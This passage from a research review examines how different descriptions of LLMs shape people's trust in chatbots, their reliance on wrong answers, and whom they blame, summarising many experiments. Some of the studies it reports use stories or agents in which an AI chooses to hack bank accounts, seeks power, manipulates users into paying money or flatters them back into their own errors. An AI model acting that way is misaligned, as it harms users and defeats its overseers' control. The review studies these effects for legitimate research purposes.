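Half of Theta's answers were right, whether or not they were contradictory. With *p* at one half, the formula reduces to

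accuracy = ½ + ½ (*r* − *w*)

The difference *r* − *w* measures calibration. Participants followed about 71% of Theta's right answers (*r*) and 80% of its wrong ones (*w*), presumably because the wrong ones matched their hunches. The formula gives an accuracy of 45.5%, close to what the researchers found.

Now suppose someone becomes more cautious and follows both right and wrong answers less often, by the same amount *d*. Her accuracy changes by (1 − 2*p*) × *d*. Take a drop of seven points, about the difference between the machine group and the others on contradictory answers:

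- If half of the contradictory answers are right, accuracy does not change.
- If only 20% are right, it rises by about four points.
- If 80% are right, it falls by about four points.

So caution about contradictions helps only when contradictions are a sign of error, as they were in the original experiment. Kim and colleagues found that when Theta's answer was wrong, people got 30% of questions right if the explanation was contradictory and 17% if it was consistent. For instance, one of Theta's answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half.

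The contradictions in the later experiment gave readers no such help. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o insert a conflicting statement in the middle of a reply, as if by mistake. The statement supported the wrong answer when Theta was right and the right answer when Theta was wrong. A careful reader could notice the contradiction but couldn't tell which part of the reply to believe.

Neither experiment measured how often contradictions accompany errors in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues generated their wrong answers by asking ChatGPT to explain why the incorrect option was correct. A model asked to justify a false answer may contradict itself more than one that makes a mistake unprompted.

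Outside an experiment, a user who notices a contradiction can also look up the answer, so caution would make them more accurate. Asking the chatbot again may help less, since ChatGPT said *Varghese* was real when Schwartz questioned it. Theta gave no sources and never replied to follow-up questions, so participants who doubted an answer had to rely on little more than intuition.

It is also unclear whether people who watched the machine video scored better than the other participants, because the appendix reports accuracy by type of answer rather than by video.

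### Why the videos hardly moved reliance

The companion video changed beliefs, but beliefs are only weakly linked to reliance. In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues found that people who attributed more cognitive capacities to LLMs followed Theta more often, with each extra point on the cognitive scale raising the odds of following an answer by about 18%. Attributing emotional capacities made no detectable difference.

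Even if that link is causal, the half point that the companion video added would raise reliance only from about 76% to 77%. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a small effect, because the estimate for each group is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. The result is still good evidence against a large effect of the videos on reliance.

Using Theta also undid some of what the videos had taught. Half of the participants rated LLMs' mental capacities before answering the questions, and half rated them afterward. Ratings of cognitive capacities were lower after using Theta, both among those who had watched the companion video (5.41 against 5.83) and among those who had watched the tool video (4.79 against 5.33). Since half of Theta's answers were wrong and half were contradictory, this may reflect Theta more than chatbots in general. Still, it suggests that what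 users see a system do can weaken the effect of how it was described to them.

What a chatbot puts in its answers can matter a good deal to how people use it. In a study with 308 participants, Kim and colleagues varied whether the chatbot Theta explained its answers and whether it linked to sources. They didn't vary how they described AI to the participants.

| What Theta gave | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Gap (points) |
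|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Explanations made people follow more right answers and more wrong ones. Sources alone made them follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which widened the gap between the two by 16 points. No experiment with videos has shown a similar improvement. The sources were real and mostly accurate, though, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Fake or irrelevant links might well have narrowed the gap instead.

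A chatbot's manner may also affect how much people trust it. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,000 interactions and found that warmth, competence and cognitive empathy (understanding another's state of mind) all predicted trust. These links were stronger for personal topics, such as relationship advice, than for objective ones. A user told that a chatbot is only a text predictor may still find it warm when they talk to it.

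### Labels, motives and a recipe for tiramisu

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether the term used for a system changes how people see it. They showed 397 people, mostly in the UK, one of ten terms and asked what they associated with it. People associated "artificial intelligence" with more human qualities than most of the other terms. They saw a "computer program" as more familiar and easier to control, and a "sophisticated statistical model" as less competent.

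Yet the term made no significant difference when the same people compared how well a system and a human would do at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison led people to think of every system simply as "not a human".

In a second experiment, 622 people read about a workplace decision and rated how much they trusted it. In one version a system assigned maintenance jobs in a factory, and in another it evaluated call-center employees from recordings of their calls. Of the six terms used for the system, "sophisticated statistical model" produced the highest trust when the system evaluated employees and the lowest when it assigned jobs.

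So statistical language has no fixed effect on trust. This is only an indirect test of the statistics framing, because "sophisticated" praises a system while "just statistics" plays it down. Every version also told readers that the system made its decision "autonomously without human intervention", which fits the agent framing better.

Descriptions of a chatbot's motives come closer to the agent framing. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues published an experiment in which 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for up to half an hour and then rated it. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about them, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told it was caring saw it that way, and 79% of those told it had no motives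 saw it as neutral, but only 44% of those told it was malicious believed it was. People who expected a caring chatbot also rated its advice higher, although the chatbots were identical across the groups.

People's expectations also affected the conversation. Half of them talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early LLM, and half to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively, and its replies became more positive in turn. When people expected manipulation, their messages and the chatbot's replies became more negative. Scientific American reported no such effect with ELIZA.

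An LLM's replies depend on what the user says to it, so a description that changes how people talk to it can partly make itself true. Chen and colleagues could not have detected this, because Theta gave the same replies whatever people thought of it. Their finding that reliance hardly changed may therefore not hold for open-ended conversation. The chatbot experiment, however, measured ratings and tone, and MIT News gives no figures on whether anyone followed the advice.

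A longer text had less effect than these few words about motives. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) gave 280 Italians one of three texts: a history of AI, an overview of how well AI performs on language and reasoning tasks, or a recipe for tiramisu. Participants then imagined using AI systems in medicine, insurance and personal relationships and rated their trust in them. Which text they read had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.203). Trust depended far more on what the AI was used for, and was highest for insurance and lowest for relationships.

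Guidi and colleagues conclude that surface-level framing has limited impact, but their texts don't support so broad a conclusion. They call the history "human-centred", but a history of AI does not describe what kind of thing an AI system is. Readers also found the performance overview harder to understand than the history (3.2 against 4.2 on a five-point scale), which may have weakened the overview's effect. The experiment still suggests that reading about AI in general is not enough to change trust in a particular use of it.

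### Which framings the experiments cover

Most of these experiments match the five framings only loosely.

| Experiment | What people saw or heard | Nearest framing | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Machine video | Autocomplete and statistics | Close, but it mixes the two and never says "only" |
| Chen and colleagues | Tool video | None | |
| Chen and colleagues | Companion video | Persona, with some agent | Loose, because it also claims that the LLM cares |
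| Kim and colleagues | Different kinds of answer, no special description | None | |
| Langer and colleagues | "Sophisticated statistical model" | Statistics | Loose, a label without an explanation |
| Langer and colleagues | "Artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and other terms | None | |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | "It has no motives" | Autocomplete or statistics | Loose, because it rules out goals but explains nothing |
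| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | "It cares about you" | Agent, with some persona | Fairly close, since it names a goal |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | "It will try to deceive you" | Agent | Fairly close, but the goal is hostile |
| Guidi and colleagues | History of AI | None | |
| Guidi and colleagues | Overview of AI's performance | Statistics | Very loose, because it uses figures to show what AI can do |

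A brief search found no experiments in which participants were told either that an LLM is a mirror or that they were talking to a character the model had learned to produce. Such experiments may exist, but for now both framings are best treated as untested.

The companion video is a poor test of the persona framing because it presents the LLM itself as the friend. In a better test, researchers would give everyone the same warm chatbot, tell some people that it cares about them and others that a model is playing a caring character, and compare how often each group follows its bad advice.

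A test of the mirror framing would need open conversation, since the framing is partly about chatbots reflecting the user's own words. Researchers could tell some participants that chatbots tend to reflect what people put into them, then count how many avoid leading questions or discount a chatbot's agreement. The spiral of tone in the 2023 experiment suggests that this reflection does occur, but the researchers didn't warn participants about it.

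### From a trivia quiz to ordinary use

People in the Theta experiment had little to lose if they were wrong about whether divers can visit Port Royal. Someone with a medical question has more reason to check an answer, and might make more use of an explanation that helps her check. She may also be more anxious for an answer and less willing to doubt it. Chen and colleagues warn that their videos could have different effects when the stakes are higher or the matter is personal.

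Another limitation is that participants in the Theta experiment watched only one video and finished the study in a median of 19 minutes, so the results do not show whether the machine group's extra caution would have lasted until the next day. Outside the experiment, people hear many descriptions of AI, often conflicting, from sources they trust to different degrees. Hearing the same description repeatedly could strengthen a small effect, while conflicting descriptions or everyday experience with a chatbot could cancel it.

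The participants in both experiments by Chen and colleagues were also unusual. More than nine in ten in each experiment had at least a four-year degree, and about two thirds were women. The researchers excluded people who said they knew a lot about AI, and later those who often used LLMs, which left participants whose views a short video could more easily change. Regular users have more experience to weigh against a video's claims, and they also rely on chatbots most.

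Studying real conversations would avoid some of these problems but introduce others. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversation records show what users say next but reveal little about what they believe or later decide. Records alone also would not show which description of AI a user had heard. The obvious next step is to assign descriptions at random and track people's actual use for weeks.

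Such a study should also vary whether viewers are told that LLMs make things up, a warning missing from all three video scripts. Even viewers of the machine video have to work out that choosing likely next words can produce a false sentence.

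## Does teaching people how AI works, or warning that it errs, make them more careful?

People who learn that AI makes mistakes, or why it makes them, often become more doubtful of it, but less often become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers have tried explaining how a system works, letting people see or act out the process, and warning that the system can be wrong. Many lessons mix these approaches, so it can be hard to tell which part had an effect.

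### Less trust, but nearly the same influence

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared an explanation with a bare disclaimer. In the first experiment, most of the 603 US adults read a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for a biased article and edited the result. A control group read about a retired radio host instead.

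Before reading the article, some people read a 174-word explanation of why AI can mislead. It covered the human biases in training data and AI's inability to tell accurate from inaccurate information as it writes. Another group read a passage of similar length praising AI's access to human knowledge and the safeguards that companies build in. A third group saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Everyone then rated their general trust in AI-generated information and their agreement with claims about trickle-down economics, which was used to measure how much they relied on the article.

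The second experiment, with 620 people, used a new article containing invented experts and statistics. The explanation was longer and described how AI can fabricate evidence. After the article, some people also read a correction, which listed common criticisms of the theory and said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading.

The table compares each group with people who read the same article, also labeled as ChatGPT's work, without any added message.

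| Message | General trust in AI information | Reliance on the article |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation (first experiment) | Fell | No clear change |
| Praise of AI (first experiment) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Disclaimer (first experiment) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Explanation (second experiment) | Fell | No clear change |
| Correction (second experiment) | No clear change | Fell |
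| Explanation and correction (second experiment) | Fell | Fell to about the control group's level |

Going by the reported test statistics, the explanation lowered trust by about 0.4 standard deviations in both experiments. Its effect on reliance is less certain, though a small one is still possible. In the first experiment, the data were nearly six times more likely if the explanation had no effect on reliance than if it had one. In the second, reliance was 0.25 standard deviations lower after the explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). The correction lowered reliance by 0.36 standard deviations, but this was not reliably more than the explanation lowered it.

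Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who became more skeptical of AI still didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the article. One passage cited research on tax incentives for startups by a Professor Michael Roberts, who doesn't exist. Someone who has just learned that AI can invent experts has a reason to look him up, but can't know he is invented without doing so. Readers also relied on the article about as much when it carried a human author's name, so they may not have been giving much weight to its source.

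The disclaimer was far shorter than the explanation and came after the article. These differences weaken the evidence against warnings and prevent the comparison from isolating the value of giving reasons. The experiments also couldn't show whether anyone became more discerning, because nobody read an accurate AI article on the topic. An explanation that made people dismiss accurate and inaccurate articles alike would have produced the same results.

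The explanation is loosely related to the idea of AI as a mirror, because it described AI as only as accurate as the human-generated data behind it. But it also covered fabrication, and it did not mention that a chatbot can reflect the user's own words.

### When doubt extends to right answers

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) included correct recommendations as well as incorrect ones. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read one of two texts. The control text was a general introduction to ChatGPT. The longer text added that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next token, showed examples of its errors and gave tips for using it. That explanation is fairly close to the autocomplete and statistics framings, although it came with warnings and advice.

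The students then worked on eight math puzzles. Each came with a real answer from ChatGPT, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Text | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| Introduction with explanation, warnings and tips | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 |

Students who read the longer text accepted fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, but only the drop for right answers was statistically significant. If anything, they became worse at telling the two apart, like User B in the 100-answer example, who rejected good advice along with bad.

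With only 19 students in one group and 17 in the other, these figures could easily change in a larger study. Puppart and Aru also excluded five people who had rushed through the longer text, which left that group with more diligent readers. But two other results fit the same pattern. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers and also fewer right ones. Across both groups, students who rejected a wrong answer found the right one only 22 times out of 69. Unlike the Theta questions, these puzzles had more than two possible answers, so a student could reject ChatGPT's wrong answer and still give a different wrong one.

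Simply telling people to be skeptical may do no better. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) gave people mock AI advice on classifying images and made the advice worse for part of the experiment. They told some participants to stay skeptical and review each piece of advice, and gave others neutral instructions. The call for skepticism did not improve performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a statement from TRR 318, the research center behind the study.

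Some warnings have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a short text warning people that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced their over-reliance on it. The experiment did not involve a chatbot, but its warning, unlike "AI can make mistakes," gave people a clue about which advice to doubt.

### "I'm not sure, but ..."

A chatbot can also attach a warning to a particular answer. In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024) tested this by asking 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers attributed to a fictitious "AI system A". The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chosen them so that half were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with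 an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Everyone could also use any other source.

People who saw the first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than people who saw none (74.8% versus 80.9%) and got more questions right (72.8% versus 63.9%). The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without AI got 74.2% of questions right, so the first-person hedges mostly undid the harm from an unusually inaccurate AI.

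In an exploratory analysis, the researchers looked at right and wrong AI answers separately. The table restates their estimates as the share of answers that people followed.

| Group and type of answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, plain | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| First-person group, hedged | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| Impersonal group, plain | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
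| Impersonal group, hedged | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |

In both groups, hedging lowered agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. These differences were small, and within each group people were not significantly more accurate on hedged answers than on plain ones. But the direction is surprising, because the researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge contained no information about whether an answer was wrong.

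The most likely explanation is that the hedges prompted people to check. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. Participants in the Theta experiment who noticed a contradiction had no sources to check, and their caution did not make them more accurate. So doubt seems to improve people's judgment when they can look for more information.

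People who saw first-person hedges wanted to use the system less (2.91 versus 3.25 on a five-point scale), but their beliefs about its competence and honesty hardly changed (3.86 versus 3.90). They didn't see it as more human, even though it called itself "I". A few participants suspected that the hedges were there to protect the system from blame, and people who take hedges that way may ignore them.

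This experiment tested the wording of answers but none of the five framings. Its answers also hedged more often than a good system's would, and the hedges were less related to accuracy. If a chatbot hedged mainly when it was wrong, people could benefit from the hedges even without checking the answers.

### Seeing the randomness for themselves

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, but users normally see only one answer. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested whether showing people ten answers at once would make them trust the model less and find it less human-like. Each of the 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, considered one question and saw, in varying order, a single answer from GPT-4, a plain list of ten, and another list of ten with similar passages highlighted.

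The number of answers made no significant difference to trust or anthropomorphism. With only 19 participants, that is weak evidence of no effect, and the participants already had little tendency to anthropomorphize things. The interviews suggest that the same display may instead have affected people in opposite ways. One student who saw conflicting answers concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about", while another thought the varied answers showed it was knowledgeable. One called the output "word salad", and another rated it very lifelike because the answers differed.

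Some students used agreement among the answers as a check on accuracy, but the majority can be wrong. One question was which of three people has an elder brother: Keira, the oldest child in her family, who has a brother; Clarissa, the youngest in hers, who also has a brother; or Olive, a youngest child who has a sister. The correct answer is Clarissa, but in a list of ten answers reproduced in the paper, eight begin by naming Keira. A user would do better to notice that some of the answers contradict themselves than to go with the majority.

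The study didn't count how many right and wrong answers people accepted, so it can't show whether seeing ten answers helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. It is only loosely relevant to the autocomplete and statistics framings, because participants saw the results of a random process but weren't taught how it works. Chen and Pu (2026), in *Using Games to Learn How Large Language Models Work*, propose a game that would teach the process more directly. The player and a computer take turns listing likely next words and picking one. Chen and Pu have not yet tested whether playing the game changes how people use AI.

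### Playing the part of an LLM

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a 15-minute interactive tutorial in which people play an LLM in training. Participants first predict missing words, then imitate example answers to questions, and finally choose whichever of two acceptable answers earns a higher reward. The tutorial starts with the idea of AI as autocomplete, then covers the later training that teaches a model which answers people prefer.

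In December 2025, 274 US adults either took the tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI. Each then dealt with one of three AI agents. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means for no charitable cause, and one helped people book a hotel while promoting "featured" ones. The payments were simulated.

People who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded, which means a smaller percentage drop in the number of people persuaded. In the scenario where the agent sought money without a cause, 32.4% of the control group paid. If the average reduction in odds applied there, about 22% would have paid after the tutorial. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 65% lower odds.

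Trust fell by similar amounts in the two groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale after the tutorial and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the video, so it can't explain the difference in persuasion. Neither can people's ratings of their own AI literacy, which rose after the tutorial but didn't predict who was persuaded. The tutorial also included examples of manipulation and emotional appeals. These, rather than the lesson on training, may have protected people by helping them recognize the agents' tactics.

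It is unclear whether the tutorial made people more discerning. It lowered the persuasion rate for the charity as well as for the agent with no cause, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge looks like general resistance. They also see signs of discernment in the amounts people gave. Among those who paid, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the control group did ($72 versus $63 on average) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 versus $61). But the tutorial also affected who paid, so these averages may compare different kinds of people. A drop in payments to the agent with no cause, without a drop in donations to the charity, would be stronger evidence of discernment.

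### Adding practice to the explanation

The best evidence of improved judgment comes from a longer lesson. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French students aged 13 to 15. In a two-hour workshop, 76 of them learned how LLMs generate text and why they err, then practiced writing prompts, judging the answers and asking again. Two days later, they and the 40 students who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which left out important information half the time.

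| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted complete prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group was clearly warier of incomplete prompts but not clearly warier of complete ones, which suggests that their wariness was selective. However, the groups did not differ significantly on a standard measure of how well students told the two kinds of prompt apart. There is better evidence of selectivity from when students went on to judge the chatbot's answers. The workshop group's verdicts depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, and incomplete prompts tended to produce worse answers.

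The workshop also seems to have taught students how to act on their doubts. Among students who did not take it, those who replaced a complete prompt with their own wording tended to get worse results, a pattern that did not appear in the workshop group. Students who asked follow-up questions tended to get better final answers only in the workshop group.

The researchers assigned whole classes to groups according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Because everyone in the workshop received both the explanation and the practice, the study can't show whether the explanation was necessary.

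Training can also change the chatbot advice that people have to judge. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that users' errors spread into a chatbot's advice, which made both the advice and the users' final results worse. A lesson in AI literacy and prompting reduced how often the chatbot directly repeated users' mistaken rankings, but their errors still got into its advice. In terms of the mirror framing, this suggests that people can learn to get less of their own thinking back.

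### Knowledge, enthusiasm and overconfidence

People who know more about AI tend to be less keen to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found this in cross-country data and six further studies, although four surveys showed that people expect the opposite. The difference was that people who knew less were more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, not that they thought it more capable or more ethical. The paper suggests that demystifying AI could reduce its appeal, and that companies might benefit from preserving the sense of magic.

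The Advertising Research Foundation (ARF) explains in *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds* that literacy in this research means objective knowledge of AI, and receptivity means interest in having AI do tasks. Neither measures how well people judge AI's answers. People who are eager to use a chatbot can still check its answers, while avoiding chatbots gives people no practice in spotting their errors. Explaining AI also doesn't always reduce enthusiasm for it, since Chen and colleagues' machine video made viewers more positive about LLMs.

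Knowing more about AI may also come with overconfidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people overestimated how well they had done with ChatGPT's help, and those with more AI literacy overestimated by more. Someone who understands next-word prediction may think she is allowing for the chatbot's errors when she is not.

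Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, favor educating users but expect diminishing returns if companies keep designing products that encourage over-reliance. They also suggest giving the public simple summaries of model performance, because a score of 85% on a technical test means little to most people. Summaries broken down by task could help people decide which answers to check, though they would need frequent updates as models change.

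## Does the explanation change whom people blame, and whether they report a failure?

A description of an AI system can change whom people blame for what it does, mainly when it changes who seems to have made the decision. Replacing human-like words with technical ones, without changing the rest of the story, seems to have little effect on blame. No published experiment seems to have tested whether any explanation makes people more likely to report a failure.

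### From a failure to a report

Before anyone else hears of a failure, a user has to notice that something happened, judge it a failure, hold someone responsible, expect a report to matter, and find somewhere to send it. By his own account, Schwartz noticed that he could not find *Varghese* but did not judge this a failure. Avianca's lawyers completed every step, helped by having an opponent to hold responsible and a judge to write to.

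A report needs every step, so its probability is a product:

*P*(report) = *n* × *f* × *a* × *m* × *c*

The letters stand for noticing a problem, judging it a failure, holding someone answerable, expecting a report to matter, and finding a channel for it. Each is the share of people who complete that step among those who completed the previous one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autocomplete explanation raises noticing from 40% to 60% but lowers the share of noticers who judge the problem a failure from 50% to 25%. The share of people who complete both steps then falls from 20% (0.4 × 0.5) to 15% (0.6 × 0.25), so reports fall by a quarter if nothing else changes.

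The table gives a plausible prediction for each framing at each step. These are guesses, not findings.

| Framing | Notices | Calls it a failure | Holds answerable | Expects a report to matter | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Invented facts, because she expects them | Less often, since inventing is normal | Whoever relied on the output | Hardly, since the system will go on guessing | No clear effect |
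| Statistics | Patterns such as bias, more than single errors | Only if errors seem too frequent | Whoever chose the data | Somewhat, as one more data point | No clear effect |
| Mirror | Flattery and easy agreement | Less often, since her own words led to it | Herself, or the people whose writing it learned from | Hardly | No clear effect |
| Persona | Behavior that is out of character | More often if the character is unkind than if it is wrong | The company that shaped the character | Somewhat, since the company can retrain it | May complain to the character |
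| Agent | Actions nobody asked for | More often, as misconduct | The AI, then its developer | Yes, if she expects an investigation | May confront the AI |

There is a little evidence on how people judge errors. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) collected written reactions to chatbot mistakes. 40% of the reactions to biased answers called the mistake minor, compared with 18% of the reactions to factual errors. Another 12% of the reactions to factual errors attributed the mistake to a human, for instance because the question was unclear. The mirror framing could encourage people to do this. However, *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) found five concerns in Reddit discussions, one of which was that users get blamed for the model's limitations.

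### A portrait by a tool or by an artist

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a machine learning system, for $432,500. Obvious, a Paris art collective, had selected, printed and marketed it. The collective had apparently used lightly altered code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer, who received none of the money. Much of the publicity credited the AI.

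In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) turned the case into an experiment. About 320 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for paid online tasks, read about an artwork made in a similar way. One version described the AI as a tool used by an artist, and the other described it as an artist. The work then either sold at a prestigious auction or led to a fine for breaking copyright law. Participants rated how responsible each party was and divided $400,000 of earnings or fines among the humans.

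The table shows how the agent description changed the answers, in standard deviations, going by the reported test statistics.

| Party | Responsibility | Share of the money or fine |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Up by about 0.3 | Not an option |
| Technologist, who wrote the learning algorithm | Up by about 0.35 | Up by about 0.5 |
| Artist, who used it to make the work | Down by about 0.4 | Down by about 0.6 |
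| Curator, who chose the work and took it to auction | No clear change | No clear change |
| Crowd, whose work the AI learned from | No clear change | No clear change |

(The paper prints a p-value of 0.0004 for the AI's responsibility, which does not fit its own test statistic. The right figure is nearer 0.005, so the result still stands.)

This experiment tests the agent framing fairly closely. The tool description matches none of the five framings, though like autocomplete it leaves the decisions to people. The result only partly supports the worry that describing AI in human terms excuses the people behind it. Participants held the person who used the system less responsible, but not the person who built it. The experiment didn't include a company, so it can't show whether one would also have been held less responsible. In both versions, participants held the artist more accountable than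 any other human.

Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions differed in more than wording. In the agent version, the AI acted independently, so readers may have been responding to different events. Separating the effect of the wording from the effect of the events requires changing only the wording.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited published articles on LLMs and recommendation systems into human-like and plain versions with the same content. One human-like passage said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading seven or eight pages of these articles, 718 US adults ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was for various harms, such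 as a customer's wasted trip after a restaurant's chatbot gave the wrong opening hours.

The human-like wording had no substantial effect on judgments of responsibility or on the other opinions in the survey, and a Bayesian analysis favored either no effect or a small one. The method could detect a change in opinion, because the views of another 97 people shifted after they read alarming articles about AI. The articles described AI in general and people then judged separate cases, so a human-like account of the restaurant incident itself might have had more effect. Still, the experiment suggests that experts will not redirect much blame just by avoiding the word "decided".

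### Who chose to break the law

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI system decided for itself in stories where it hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user tells the AI to make money that way. In another, the user only asks it to make money, and the AI chooses hacking. In a third, the AI starts to seek power and chooses both the goal and the method. About 160 people in the UK and US each read one version and rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

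| What the AI chose | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Causal role: AI | Causal role: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47 | 87 | 62 | 82 |
| The method | 74 | 50 | 80 | 51 |
| The goal and the method | 73 | 49 | 78 | 48 |

People shifted blame to the AI when it chose the method, and shifted no more when it also chose the goal. The agent framing describes AI as both pursuing goals and choosing actions, and this evidence suggests that the choice of actions accounts for most of the shift in blame. The evidence about framing is weak, because the stories reported different events. But early accounts of a real incident often leave it unclear how much the AI decided, so the way the incident is described could determine how much readers think it decided.

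People still blamed humans more than machines for the same conduct. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person chose to hack the accounts, blame for the person averaged 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made that choice.

Another of their experiments added the AI's developer, a company that had either skipped its security tests or ignored the results. Participants gave the company a large causal role, which reduced the responsibility they assigned to the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. So people can blame an AI heavily and also blame its developer. But the company had clearly done something wrong in these stories, and an explanation that merely names the developer might have less effect.

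The last experiment in the series comes closest to a change of explanation. In it, 160 people read about an LLM that interpreted the request and planned the steps, and a separate "agentic tool" that carried them out, instead of "an AI system". When the AI side chose to hack, the user's blame was 28, compared with 50 among people who had read about a single system. The LLM received 70 and the tool 79. The more technical account seems to have given readers more parts of the AI to blame, though one might expect it to shift responsibility back to humans. The comparison is imperfect because Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups for separate studies, and the groups' average ages were 45 and 38.

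### When nobody knows who made the mistake

In the hacking stories, it is clear who did what. With office mistakes it is often less clear, and people tend to blame the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team, either two people or a person and an AI, that had mishandled loans, for instance by discriminating against applicants. The story didn't show which member had erred. Participants then divided the responsibility between the two members on a slider, where 100 put all of it on one human member. In some studies, they imagined being that member.

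People assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility when the teammate was an AI. In the first study, people who imagined themselves on the team took 48 points when working with an AI and 41 when working with a human colleague. Onlookers judging a team that had falsified clients' records gave the employee about 65 points when the teammate was an AI and 51 when the teammate was human.

Participants also thought the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague, and this statistically accounted for slightly less than half of the difference in the study that examined it. However, they rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may have been justifying a judgment they had already made. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, which leaves more room for chance findings, although the effect appeared in all four.

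Both sets of results fit the idea that people blame whoever seems to have had a choice. If that is right, an expert who calls AI "just statistics" could shift blame toward the employee working with it, who may have had neither the time nor the skill to check its work. Epstein and colleagues mention Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", and give the example of a traveler shouting at airline staff who had nothing to do with the canceled flight. Nobody has tested whether the statistics framing has this effect. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a person, not two descriptions of an AI, and their slider did not let participants assign blame to the bank or the company that supplied the software.

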